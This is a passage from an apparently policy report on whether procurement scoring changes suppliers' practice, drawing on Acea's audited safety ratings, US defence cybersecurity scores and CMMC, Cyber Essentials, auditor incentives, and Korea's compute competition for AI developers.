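The economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied the effect in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), using data from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for small jobs. They measured how closely each application fitted the job advertised. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers with well-tailored applications before language models arrived, but not afterwards.

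Galdin and Silbert then modelled what would happen in the market if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In their simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. An employer on the site has much less information than a government department, which also sees certificates, accounts and earlier projects. But a criterion that depends entirely on a written answer is close to the case they studied.

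In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, the country's main funder of medical research, limited each lead researcher to six applications a year after finding that some were submitting large numbers of applications that AI may have helped to write. One person had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The limit saves reviewers time, but it doesn't help them tell which of the six applications describe work the applicant can do.

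When bidders can write convincing plans with little effort, their marks in a tender are likely to cluster near the top. If careless bidders use a language model to raise their security plans from five marks out of ten to the eight that careful bidders get, the criterion no longer separates the two groups, and the careless bidders lose their reason to improve.

Smaller companies may benefit, at least at first. A firm that could never afford a bid specialist can now produce an answer that looks like a specialist's work. If its practice is good, the old scoring undervalued it. The buyer loses information about careless firms but stops penalising good firms that write badly. Which effect is larger depends on how well the writing reflected the quality of the work in the first place.

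Asking bidders to disclose their use of AI doesn't solve this. British guidance allows departments to ask, but not to score the answer. That seems right, because the answer doesn't show whether the procedures described in a bid exist. A company may use a language model to describe real procedures, or invent procedures without one.

AI could also make checking easier. GO Lab suggests that simple AI tools could help authorities combine data on contracts and spot patterns in what suppliers deliver. A tool like this could flag a supplier that promises the same 20 apprentices in five contracts. But it needs records of delivery, which many authorities lack.

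### Can paperwork start real change?

On one view, a company may end up following a policy it wrote only to win points. Somebody has to write the policy, answer the buyer's questions and produce the annual report. That person may get a budget and a seat in meetings, and then start asking colleagues why they haven't done what the company promised.

The techUK survey offers some support. In it, 68.7% of larger companies and 52.7% of smaller ones said they had changed their corporate social responsibility strategy, including the time and money they committed, because of the government's policy. These figures are high for a criterion that usually carried about a tenth of the score. However, techUK suggests that some companies may have adapted their strategies "simply to 'tick a box'". A company might also have moved money from a charity it had chosen to one that earned marks, changing its behaviour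 without increasing its effort.

Better evidence comes from American rules on equal employment. Companies with large federal contracts had to write affirmative action plans, which set out how they would recruit and promote women and minorities. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly examined 708 private workplaces over three decades. They compared how the share of women and Black people in management changed under different diversity programmes.

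Training managers about bias and evaluating them on diversity did little. The most effective programmes made somebody responsible for diversity, through a plan, a committee or a full-time member of staff. Training and other programmes also worked better in workplaces that had done this. Some programmes also worked better at employers under the federal rules, who typically made a manager responsible for compliance.

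This supports a limited version of the argument, in which paperwork can lead to change if it gives a person or group the job of bringing that change about. But those employers also answered to a federal agency that could review their compliance. The researchers also could not assign programmes to workplaces at random, so a company that appointed a diversity manager may already have cared more about diversity than one that only bought a training course.

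Responsible staff matter on the buyer's side as well. In Parallel Parliament's *Government Procurement Debate* (2025), an MP described a group of contracts in Glasgow under which trainees did 11.4% of the weeks worked. Almost half of the new trainee places went to people from the city's most disadvantaged areas. The MP credited support from senior managers and enough staff from the start, which made training a normal part of how officials bought services and managed contracts.

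The Glasgow figures don't show how many trainees the contractors would have hired anyway. But promising weeks of trainee work is better than describing commitment, because the contractor needs a trainee on site to keep the promise, and an official can count the weeks while there is still time to complain.

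## What happens when audited safety decides who wins the next contract?

Acea, a utility that supplies electricity and water to about 1.6 million customers in and around Rome, pays contractors to maintain its electricity grid, which involves replacing transformers, putting up poles and digging up cables. After some fatal accidents, Acea began in 2007 to rate how carefully its contractors worked, and it told them that the ratings would help decide who won future contracts. It based the ratings on what inspectors had seen at the contractors' earlier sites instead of on what the contractors promised for the next one.

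In *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023) analysed almost ten years of inspections and found that the share of checks contractors passed rose from about 25% to about 90%. This is probably the strongest evidence that a scored safety record can change how companies work, although the ratings counted in auctions for only 13 months.

### How Acea rated its contractors

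Until 16 October 2007, Acea's engineers wrote a memo about each site they visited. From then on they carried tablets with a fixed list of 136 items, and marked each item as a pass, a fail or impossible to inspect. They checked, for example, whether the site had a fire extinguisher, whether workers wore protective equipment and whether a trench was the right width. The engineers classed 51 of the items as closely related to safety. Most of the others concerned the quality of the work.

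A typical visit covered only about 34 items. About 85% of those concerned safety, probably because every site needs fences and helmets, while an inspector can check a cable joint only if the site has one.

Each item had a weight between 2 and 10, with an average of 8.5 for safety items and 6.2 for the rest. A contractor's rating was the weighted share of checks it had passed in the previous 12 months.

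Acea chose sites and inspectors at random to keep contractors from tidying up one site for a planned visit or winning over one inspector. Each week it drew the sites from those where contractors were working, and it drew each team of three inspectors from about 12 engineers.

In the scored auctions, Acea combined the rating with the discount, which is how far a bid was below the maximum price it had set:

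Score = 0.75 × discount + 0.25 × rating

Suppose the maximum price is €500,000. A company with a rating of 70 bids €350,000, a 30% discount, and scores 40. A company with a rating of 90 bids €375,000, a 25% discount, and scores 41.25. The higher-rated company wins, although it charges €25,000 more.

A company whose rating stayed at 25 while its rivals reached 90 would have needed a discount almost 22 percentage points larger than theirs, or about €108,000 on this contract. Andreyanov and colleagues estimate that the average winner's profit was about €8,000, so few companies could have afforded to stay that far behind. By comparison, for a low bidder, the gigafactory security item is worth about 5% of the price.

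Acea's contracts had always included penalties for poor work, but Acea never enforced them because Italian courts were too slow. Acea could, however, lower a contractor's rating without going to court.

### What changed on the sites

Acea did not tell contractors that it intended to score their records until 20 December 2007, two months after inspections began. It held four more meetings with them over the next 13 months. It showed them how a better rating would help them win contracts, told each company its own rating in private and published the spread of ratings across all companies. The first scored auction took place in 2010.

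| Share of checks passed | Before the announcement | Between announcement and first scored auction | During scored auctions (2010–11) | After scoring ended (2011–17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site safety | 31% | 75% | 92% | 96% |
| Site organisation, such as fences and signs | 10% | 61% | 84% | 94% |
| Documents | 33% | 65% | 84% | 93% |
| Carrying out the work | 19% | 84% | 97% | 98% |
| Vehicles and equipment | 70% | 93% | 96% | 95% |

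Contractors were already passing more than 80% of checks in the months before the first scored auction, so most of the improvement came while price alone still decided who won.

Compliance jumped after four of the five meetings, and contractors improved most on the items that would earn them the most. This suggests that they were responding to the auctions, although the new tablets might have made them more careful even if Acea had never mentioned the auctions. Contractors were more likely to fail an item with a high weight before the announcement, but more likely to pass it afterwards. They also did better on items that engineers thought a company could fix within a month at little cost, as one would expect if companies were really fixing things.

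The baseline is the weakest part of the evidence. The 25% figure comes from roughly 50 inspection visits over two months. No other utility ran the same checks, so there is no comparison group for compliance itself.

The energy regulator's blackout records for all the larger distributors provide an outside check. After 2007, Acea's customers lost about 43 fewer minutes of power a year to long blackouts than the trend at other utilities predicted. They also had fewer short blackouts and more planned power cuts, which suggests more maintenance. Leaks from Acea's water pipes, which the new inspections did not cover, did not change relative to leaks elsewhere. Acea is only one company, and something else it did to its grid in those years could explain part of the difference. Still, these results make it unlikely that contractors had only learned to please inspectors, or that they neglected everything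 outside the list.

### Did contractors change, or did better ones win?

Andreyanov and colleagues conclude that contractors changed their behaviour. Companies that won often and companies that won rarely both improved, and the statistical estimates also support this conclusion. Compliance rose at four dates, by a total of 47 percentage points. The total is still 44 points when each contractor is compared only with itself, and 42 when each contract is compared only with itself.

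The last comparison is the most convincing. A company in the middle of a job has already won it, so a better choice of winner can't explain why its site became safer halfway through.

Of the 70 companies that had bid in the auctions before the announcement, 36 never bid again, and only three new ones joined. But the last bids of those 36 were spread over the preceding years, with no cluster just before the announcement, and their winning bids had been similar to those of the companies that stayed. Nobody knows whether the 36 were less safe, because many of them had probably left before the new inspections began.

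Nearly every company had improved its rating by the time of the scored auctions, so the rating had little effective weight in choosing winners. The average rating was about 88 across all bids and 90 among the winners, so choosing better companies added perhaps two points to an improvement of about 65. All the ratings lay between 76 and 100, a gap that could change a bid's score by at most 6 points. Discounts ranged up to 44%, so price could change the score by as much as 33 points.

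It is less certain that the points caused the change. Acea dropped the scoring in 2011 after bidders complained and its lawyers disagreed over whether the system was legal. It went back to choosing on price, yet compliance stayed around 90% until the data end in April 2017.

Contractors may have kept the equipment and habits they had acquired, or feared that the scoring would return. They also had a new reason to be careful, because Acea now let inspectors suspend work if they found major problems. Random inspections with that power might have been enough from the beginning. The study can't rule this out because Acea never tried them without the promise of scored auctions. Acea still inspects and rates its suppliers. Its *Sustainability of the supply chain* reports about 15,800 worksite safety inspections for 2025.

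### What the improvement cost

In the year after the announcement, Acea's prices fell by 6–7% of the maximum price compared with those at other Italian utilities, although one would expect contractors to charge more for safer work. Inspectors could rate only companies with work under way, so contractors bid lower to win jobs and build up a record. Once most of them had good ratings, prices returned to roughly their old level, though the estimate for this period is also compatible with a rise or fall of 8%.

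Prices fell again by 3–5% during the scored auctions. Andreyanov and colleagues treat this figure with more caution because the new formula also changed how companies bid. They built a model to estimate what the same companies would have charged in these auctions if price alone had decided the winner. The difference was about 0.2% of the maximum price, too small to distinguish from zero.

In the model, scoring led to winners with slightly higher costs, but it also cut winners' profits by about 12%, or €1,100 per contract. Low-cost companies with poor records could no longer win as easily, so they had to accept lower margins. Contractors also paid for the new fences and equipment themselves, and unsurprisingly they opposed the system.

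In the scored auctions, companies with better ratings tended to charge more. The scoring formula partly causes this pattern, because a company with a poor rating can rank near the top only with a very low price.

Andreyanov and colleagues estimate the benefit of fewer blackouts at €6.6 million a year. Under their most pessimistic assumption about prices, the reform cost Acea €2.2 million a year, so it was good value if it caused most of the reduction in blackouts.

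Their estimate of lives saved is much less credible. The study measured precautions, not injuries, so the researchers relied on an engineers' rule of thumb that 200,000–300,000 small lapses lead to one fatal accident. They assumed that preventing each such accident would save all four workers on an average site, which implies that the reform saved more than two lives a year. But a search of local newspapers had found only four deaths in 15 years on Acea's jobs, and the reform can't have prevented more deaths than would have occurred without it. Contractors almost certainly did work more safely.

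### American ratings with less force

US federal agencies have rated their contractors since the 1990s, on a far larger scale. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the “Past Performance” of Federal Contractors*, a 2015 report for Congress, describes the rules at that time. Agencies had to rate most contracts above $150,000 at least once a year and again when the contract ended. They judged quality, cost control, timeliness, management and the use of small subcontractors, and stored the results in a shared database.

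Agencies negotiating larger contracts generally had to consider past performance as well as price, but each agency decided how much past performance counted. The rules required agencies to use recent ratings but did not specify the purpose, and the rules on choosing a winner did not expressly require officials to consult them. The White House's procurement office had expected agencies eventually to rely almost entirely on the ratings to judge a company's record, but according to the Congressional Research Service, this does not seem to have happened.

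Some ratings were evidently late, incomplete or wrong. Congress passed laws requiring strategies to make ratings "timely, accurate and complete" after reports that companies had won new work despite performing badly. Until 2013, agencies had no shared definitions of grades such as "exceptional" and "marginal".

Officials also have reasons to be generous. They must show the contractor its rating, and the contractor can submit a rebuttal. If they still disagree, a more senior official reviews the case. Since 2004, courts have begun to accept lawsuits over ratings, although they may lack the power to order a change. A harsh rating can therefore create months of work for the official who gave it, and officials can avoid lawsuits by rating generously. The law keeps ratings confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how many are inflated.

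Andreyanov and colleagues cite the American database as proof that a government can monitor contractors on a large scale, but it proves only that a government can collect many ratings. Those ratings are broad judgements, often made by the office that has to keep working with the contractor. Acea's inspectors, by contrast, were chosen at random for each visit and recorded specific facts, such as whether a site had a fire extinguisher.

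### Promises measured in days

American highway authorities use A+B bidding to reward builders for promising to finish sooner, then charge them under the contract for each day they run late. This gets builders to keep their promises without relying on their track records.

If the reward and the charge are both $50,000 a day, a builder that could finish in 120 days gains nothing by promising 100, because it improves its bid by $1 million and later pays $1 million in charges. The authority can catch the false promise without an expert, since any driver can see whether the road is open.

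Lewis and Bajari (2011), in *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*, studied highway projects that California awarded between 2003 and 2008. Contracts whose bids were scored on completion time finished 30–40% faster than otherwise similar ones, and the benefit to commuters was larger than the increase in cost. In a 2009 draft with the same title, Bajari and Lewis put the net gain at $359 million, or 6.8% of the value of the contracts.

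Standard highway contracts also have a penalty for lateness, but Bajari and Lewis describe it as small. The comparison therefore suggests that the size of the penalty matters, along with the points in the auction, but it can't separate their effects because A+B contracts have both a larger penalty and the points.

The California result alone also doesn't show that builders changed how they worked, since scoring bids on completion time also helps naturally fast builders win. In *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk*, Lewis and Bajari used daily records of planned work, hours worked and delays from highway contracts in Minnesota. They found evidence that builders adjust their effort to the incentives in the contract.

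Speed is unusually easy to buy. A builder that hurries may put its workers at risk or lay a worse surface, and a daily charge does nothing to prevent either.

### Few awards, years apart

Acea awarded about 43 contracts a year to a few dozen regular bidders. A contractor that improved its safety in spring could expect several chances to benefit by the following spring, while its good inspections still counted. By contrast, a company that loses the gigafactory tender may never have another to bid on.

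The incentive is much weaker when the next tender is years away. Suppose a good security record would be worth €20 million to an operator in its next tender. If that tender is ten years away and the operator discounts future income at 10% a year, the record is worth less than €8 million today, even if the operator is certain to bid and win. A company that expects no further tender gains nothing from the record.

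A consortium formed for a single bid also has no record. Acea had a similar problem with newcomers, so it gave any company with fewer than seven inspections in the past year the average rating of the bidders in that auction. This was fair to new companies, but a company with a poor record could have got a better rating with no record at all. If every bidder were a new consortium, this rule would give them all the same rating. The buyer would have to rate the companies behind each consortium instead, using records from centres they already run.

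Some of those records could be as objective as Acea's. An inspector can check whether a data centre locks its server cages, closes old accounts and can restore its backups. Model safety is harder to inspect, because developers and governments have not agreed on a list of practices that an inspector could mark as pass or fail.

Independent inspection should be easier to arrange. A buyer can't choose at random among sites if each operator has only one, but it can choose the inspection day at random and rotate the inspectors. Acea said its new inspections cost no more than the old memos.

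European law may be a bigger obstacle. Acea's lawyers disagreed about the principle that a buyer should score the bid and not the bidder. Todesco, in an article for Bocconi University, notes that the EU's 2014 directive lets buyers use past performance to limit who may bid. Acea instead gave points for it. However, the Dutch employment agency scored companies on past results for years, and the gigafactory tender gives marks for experience with comparable centres. A buyer that ties a bidder's record closely to the work it is buying may therefore have more freedom to score it than Acea's lawyers feared.

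Competitions for processor time are closer to Acea's conditions. Research groups need time repeatedly, the awards are smaller, and a supercomputing centre can see some of what its users do, such as whether they share passwords. The law is also less of a problem, since the European Research Council already counts a lead researcher's track record among its main criteria. A centre could keep a record of each group's conduct and use it in the next round. But its logs cover how a group uses the machine, so they would reveal very little about whether the group tests its models for dangerous abilities.

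A gigafactory operator could lose its Phase 2 money, but that threat is a weak substitute for competition over a next contract. An Acea contractor with a poor rating could lose the next job to a rival, whereas a gigafactory operator will have no rival for the expansion of its own centre. The operator will also know that a buyer that withholds the money has to settle for a smaller centre.

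## Have security requirements in government contracts improved suppliers' security?

Since 2016, the US Defense Department has required suppliers that hold its sensitive data to secure their networks. For years it mostly took their word that they had done so, and auditors who checked often found that they hadn't. Suppliers now report much better security than they did in 2022, and some of that improvement is probably real. But the figures come from suppliers' answers to surveys by firms that sell them security services, and none of the surveys compares them with similar companies that do no defence work.

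Security requirements in government contracts are the closest precedent for a security criterion in a public compute award. They cover the same matters, such as passwords, software fixes and old accounts, and a company that ignores them risks losing contracts. But they are pass-or-fail, so they can show what companies do to qualify but not what they would do to outscore a rival.

### From a duty to a score

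The rules protect "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. Technical drawings of a weapon part are a typical example. A supplier that holds such information has to meet 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the US government's standards institute. These include asking users for a second proof of identity besides a password and disabling accounts that nobody uses.

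At first, a supplier could comply by having a plan to meet the requirements. According to the DoD inspector general's report *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023), bidders attested that they complied or would comply, and contracting officials had no process for checking these claims.

In November 2020 the department began to require a score from suppliers. According to its inspectors' slides (DIBCAC, 2020), a company that meets every requirement scores 110. Each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points, depending on how much it matters, with almost no credit for partial work. A company without multifactor authentication loses five points, while one that leaves unused accounts open loses one. All the deductions together come to 313, so the lowest possible score is −203.

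The company scores itself and enters the result in a government database. Under the contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), it also enters the date of the assessment, a description of the system covered and the date by which it expects to reach a score of 110. The clause set no minimum score, so a company could bid with a score of −203 if that score was on file.

Government inspectors can check a score in two ways. In a "medium" assessment they read the company's documents and discuss them with its staff. In a "high" assessment they also watch employees at work to see whether the controls are effective. Under the official method, a self-assessment provides only "a low level of confidence", according to a summary by the consultancy ITG.

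The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to replace trust with proof. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), from Congress's audit office, describes its three levels:

| Level | What the supplier holds | Requirements | Who checks under the full plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An outside assessor every three years if the information is defence-related, otherwise the company |
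| 3 | The most critical controlled information | 134 | Government inspectors, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. At Level 2, a company with some gaps can qualify if it scores at least 88 and closes them within 180 days. Most five-point gaps must be closed before it qualifies, so a company can't make up for a serious weakness with many small strengths, whereas it could under the EU gigafactory tender's security item.

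### What the auditors found

Between 2018 and 2023, the inspector general published five audits of 29 contractors. Four of the five found contractors that did not enforce strong passwords or two-factor authentication, and four found contractors that were slow to identify or fix flaws in their systems. One audit, from 2020, examined two contractors that worked with military AI data and technology, and led to 14 cybersecurity recommendations.

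A 2022 audit by the US Department of Defense's Office of Inspector General covered ten academic and research contractors, which resemble the groups that apply for public compute. Four did not disable accounts after long periods of inactivity, five did not protect sensitive data on removable media such as USB drives, and two did not encrypt workstation hard drives. Contracting officers had not checked whether the contractors met the security requirements.

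These audits show that a contractual duty alone did not secure the companies' networks, but they can't show how common the failures were. For the 2019 audit, DoD OIG chose a nonrandom sample of 26 of 12,075 contractors and assessed the security of only nine.

The audits also don't compare contractors' self-assessed scores with scores from inspections. The department keeps both in one database, so it could calculate the average gap, but it doesn't make companies' scores public.

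A legal settlement made public one gap between a supplier's security score for itself and a consultant's score for it. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the true score was −142. The 246-point difference is more than three-quarters of the whole scale, though a case that reaches the Justice Department is likely to be extreme.

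A survey of 302 contractors by the security firm CyberSheath gives a rough idea of the more ordinary gap. Of those that had gone through an outside assessment, 63% passed at the first attempt (MeriTalk, 2026). So more than a third were not ready, though they presumably thought they were when they paid for the assessment. Companies that had not yet tried were probably less prepared.

### Who exposes a false score

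A company that lies about its security to win government money can face a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. It may have to pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of up to $27,018 (as of 2023) for each false claim. Anyone who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. In October 2021 the Justice Department started an initiative to use this law against suppliers that misrepresent their cybersecurity.

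Five settlements show how such cases come to light:

| Supplier | Settlement | Allegation | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | $9 million | Misled agencies about how far it complied | A former cybersecurity director |
| Penn State University, 2024 | $1.25 million | Misstated when it would meet the requirements and did not follow its plans | The former chief information officer of its research laboratory |
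| MORSECORP, 2025 | $4.6 million | Left its score of 104 in the database after learning it was wrong | A whistleblower |
| Raytheon and related companies, 2025 | $8.4 million | Did defence work on an internal network that did not comply | A former director of engineering |
| Georgia Tech, 2025 | $875,000 | Reported a score of 98 for a system that did not exist | Two former members of its cybersecurity team |

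A settlement does not prove the allegation, and suppliers often settle without admitting liability. But all five lawsuits began when someone with inside knowledge, who could receive a reward, came forward, and none began with a routine government inspection. MORSECORP's whistleblower, for example, received $851,000.

This makes the threat greater for large companies than for small ones. A large company employs security specialists who know the true score, and any of them could report it. In a machine shop of 15 people, the owner may be the only person who has read the requirements. Small businesses make up about three-quarters of defence suppliers, so the chance of detection could be very low for much of the market. In a scoring auction, the penalty would then have to be very large to make honesty more profitable than overstating the score.

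MORSECORP's response also suggests that being caught motivates a company more than knowing about a problem does. The company corrected its score in June 2023, eleven months after the consultant's warning and three months after a government subpoena.

The inspector general's staff had helped with five investigations under the initiative by October 2023. All five contractors had been slow to find or fix flaws in their systems, and four had not scanned those systems for malicious software. An inspector could have found these basic failures in a day or two, long before a lawsuit.

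### Better scores and less confidence

The scores contractors give themselves have risen a lot. In CyberSheath's surveys, the average was −25 in 2022, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). MeriTalk reports averages of 33 for 2025 and 51 for 2026. A company with 51 points still doesn't meet at least 12 of the 110 requirements and is well below the 88 points needed to qualify at Level 2.

Over the same period, contractors became less sure that their scores were right. The share of those with a submitted score who were extremely or very confident in its accuracy fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026.

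One possible explanation is that companies examined their systems more closely as outside assessments approached, and found problems they had missed. If so, their old scores were too high, and their security has improved more than the average scores suggest. Another is that some companies raised their scores to look ready and know they could not defend them. Each explanation may be true of some companies, and only inspections could show which is more common.

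Acea's contractors also improved well before their safety records counted in auctions. But Acea's own engineers measured that improvement, whereas CyberSheath relied on companies' own reports and sells services to those that fall short of the requirements.

### A gate that closed before it opened

Phase 1 of CMMC began on 10 November 2025 and required only self-assessments. Phase 2 was due a year later and would have required outside assessments for many contracts, but the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended it on 13 July 2026. The department's *About CMMC* states that self-assessments and "select government-led assessments" continue, and that companies must still protect the information.

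Few companies had obtained a certificate by then. The compliance firm Summit 7 (2025) counted 366 companies with Level 2 certificates in October 2025. About seven months later, 1,042 companies had one, or 1.4% of the roughly 76,598 that would need it. The later figures come from *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* (2026), an article by the IT provider Infonaligy that cites the accreditation body's data.

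There were too few assessors to check every company, so low uptake doesn't mean that the other 98.6% were insecure. GAO reports that the accreditation body had authorised 92 assessment firms by December 2025. To assess 76,598 companies once every three years, each firm would have to complete about 278 assessments a year, or more than one every working day. If the department had kept its deadline and applied it widely, it would have shut out some careful companies only because they couldn't get an appointment.

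Most companies apparently didn't stop spending on certification when the requirement was suspended. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports on a survey by Redspin, an assessment firm, in which most respondents were still working towards a Level 2 certificate or already had one. Spending on cybersecurity was largely unchanged, although 24% had moved money to security priorities outside CMMC. Companies may have expected the requirement to return, or their larger customers may have kept asking for certificates. Companies that answer an assessor's survey are also likely to be among the most committed to certification.

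The same survey gives another reason to distrust what companies say about themselves. MeriTalk notes that 96% of respondents were confident their score would hold up in a review, but only 60% said they had a current score on file.

### The cost of proof

The main objection to CMMC is that it drives small companies out of the market. The law firm Troutman (2026) cites a Small Business Administration estimate that certification can cost a small company up to about $593,800. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) puts the total cost to small businesses at more than $7 billion and reports that government researchers expected many companies to leave. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, called the costs "prohibitive" when she announced the suspension, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model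 Certification Requirements*.

The department's estimates from 2021 were far lower, at between $4,042 and $117,768 per assessment. The larger figure probably includes the cost of meeting the requirements as well as the cost of proving compliance. Companies that hold sensitive defence information have been required to do the compliance work since 2016. Part of the cost of certification is therefore for work they already had to do, and a company that faces a very large bill may have failed to meet the requirements for years.

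Small suppliers find compliance harder to afford, because much of the cost is the same whether a company has $1 million of defence work or $1 billion. If a small supplier leaves, the average security of the remaining suppliers may rise even if none of them has improved. That doesn't help the department if the company that left was the only one making a particular part.

In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argued against loosening the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, supports cutting duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations but defends the use of private assessors. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that universities asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's experts. Each would benefit from what it asks for, but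 they may still be right.

*Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and that over half favoured the pause. Davies also objected that an assessment checks a company at one point in time, and that "Compliance doesn't equal security". This is a good reason to check more often, but not to rely on self-assessments, which also happen at one point in time and are much easier to fake. *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that in late October the review's task force outlined short- and medium-term changes.

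Some ways of checking a network cost less than a full audit. The National Security Agency offers defence suppliers free automated tests that imitate an attack on their internal systems. Just over 500 of the department's approximately 200,000 suppliers were using them in August 2025. The government can also inspect companies on a fairly large scale. In one year, companies that handle classified material underwent more than 4,600 security reviews and had over 800 documented violations, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026).

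### Britain's shorter list

The British government asks for much less. Since October 2014 it has required suppliers on certain central government contracts, such as those involving citizens' personal data, to hold a certificate called Cyber Essentials or to show equivalent protection. The scheme requires five controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on who has access, and protection against malicious software. For the basic certificate, a company answers a questionnaire and an outside body reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, a tester also examines a sample of the company's machines.

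Some of the requirements are precise. For example, a company has to install fixes for serious flaws within 14 days. A tester can check this, so a well-written bid can't make up for failing to do it.

Researchers at Lancaster University examined whether the five controls would stop attacks on small companies' networks. They found that the controls would at least partly protect against nearly all of 200 known flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet. This is good evidence that the controls work against common attacks when a company has them in place. It doesn't show how many certified companies have them in place, or how many adopted them because of a contract.

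The British government often cites insurance data in which organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer claims than those without them. But companies that chose certification may already have had better staff, newer computers and more cautious managers, which may account for the whole difference.

A private buyer has come closer to testing the effect of a requirement. St James's Place, a British wealth manager, made Cyber Essentials Plus compulsory for the more than 2,000 small advice firms that work under its name, and reported a fall of about 80% in security incidents. Because the rule applied to all of them, the fall can't be explained by careful firms choosing to get certified. But there was no comparison group, so other measures St James's Place took at the time may account for some of the fall. The advice firms also depend on St James's Place for their business, which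 gives it more power over them than most public buyers have over a supplier.

### What a certificate proves

Commercial certificates leave more to the company's judgement. Gigafactory bidders must have ISO 27001 certification or be working towards it. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and justifies which controls it applies. SOC 2, which is common among American cloud providers, is an accountant's report on the controls a company says it has. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over several months, which makes it much more useful to a buyer that cares about what the company does in practice.

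Even an accurate audit report can miss weaknesses that attackers exploit. LastPass, a password manager, had SOC 2 reports when attackers stole backups of its customers' password vaults in 2022. The attackers got in by planting malicious software on an engineer's home computer, which an audit of company systems is unlikely to cover.

The company also usually chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied this problem in an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required polluting factories to hire private auditors. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

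In Gujarat, the regulator assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories also cut their pollution, which they had little reason to do when they could pay for a favorable report. Because the factories were chosen at random, selection can't explain these results. The study covered air pollution rather than computer security, but the auditor's incentive is the same in both.

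CMMC has more safeguards than most commercial schemes because government inspectors check assessors' own security before those assessors can certify anyone else. But the supplier still chooses and pays its assessor. A Defense Department audit also found gaps in how assessment firms were authorised, according to a law firm's article, *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks*.

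### What the controls leave out

The American requirements protect the government's information, which usually doesn't include an AI company's model weights. GAO quotes a definition that excludes information a company keeps in its own systems if it neither came from the government nor was created for it. A developer could therefore get a perfect score for the network that holds its defence contracts while storing its most valuable model on another network that no assessor has seen. A buyer of public compute that wanted to protect weights would have to name them in the contract.

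The 110 requirements are also not designed to stop a determined foreign intelligence service. Level 3 adds 24 of the 35 extra requirements that the standards institute recommends against such attackers, but only for select contracts. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model, including bribing staff and tampering with hardware. They defined five levels of security and concluded that no one could yet reach the highest, which is meant to withstand the most capable states.

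Insiders are a particular problem because they have authorised access. The American standard requires companies to limit each employee's access and train staff to recognise insider threats. These measures help against employees who don't need access to the model weights, but much less against researchers who work with them every day.

Availability gets less attention than secrecy. Davies complained that CMMC "nowhere" mentions how to protect a production line, because it is all about data. A computing centre's cooling and power systems use similar equipment, and an attacker who shut them down could stop the centre without stealing any data.

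The rules also change slowly. CMMC still uses the 2020 version of the standard, although the institute published a new one in May 2024. Officials told GAO that updating assessors' training and examinations after a rule change could take up to a year.

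## Have AI developers and researchers changed practice when compute or funding depended on it?

South Korea has run two rounds of a competition in which AI developers win or lose publicly funded processors. Judging by the published scores, the last team to qualify in the second round could probably have scored zero on safety and kept its place. A rule about how teams built their models had a much greater effect, removing one of the country's largest AI developers in the first round.

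Universities and research funders have also attached ethics and equality conditions to funding. Researchers often say that these conditions changed their work, but there is much less independent evidence of change.

### Safety inside a national benchmark

Korea's Independent AI Foundation Model project aims to produce large AI models that do not depend on foreign suppliers. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The ministry planned to eliminate one team every six months, according to Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*.

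Teams that remain in the competition get more processors. Support grew from about 500 of NVIDIA's B200 chips in late 2025 to 768 in early 2026, and each of the three remaining teams is due to get about 1,000 in the second half of 2026. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation*, values this latest support at 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team.

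In both rounds, benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) carried 40 of the 100 points, an expert panel 35 and users 25. Digital Today describes how the ministry divided the benchmark points in January 2026:

- 20 points for 13 international tests that every team took
- 10 points for five tests that compared each team's model with a leading foreign one
- 10 points for a national benchmark from the National Information Society Agency

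The national benchmark covered mathematics, knowledge, long documents, reliability and safety. The agency tested the last two jointly with Korea's AI Safety Institute. If the five subjects counted equally, safety was worth 2 points out of 100. LG won the round with 90.2 points, 10.5 above the average.

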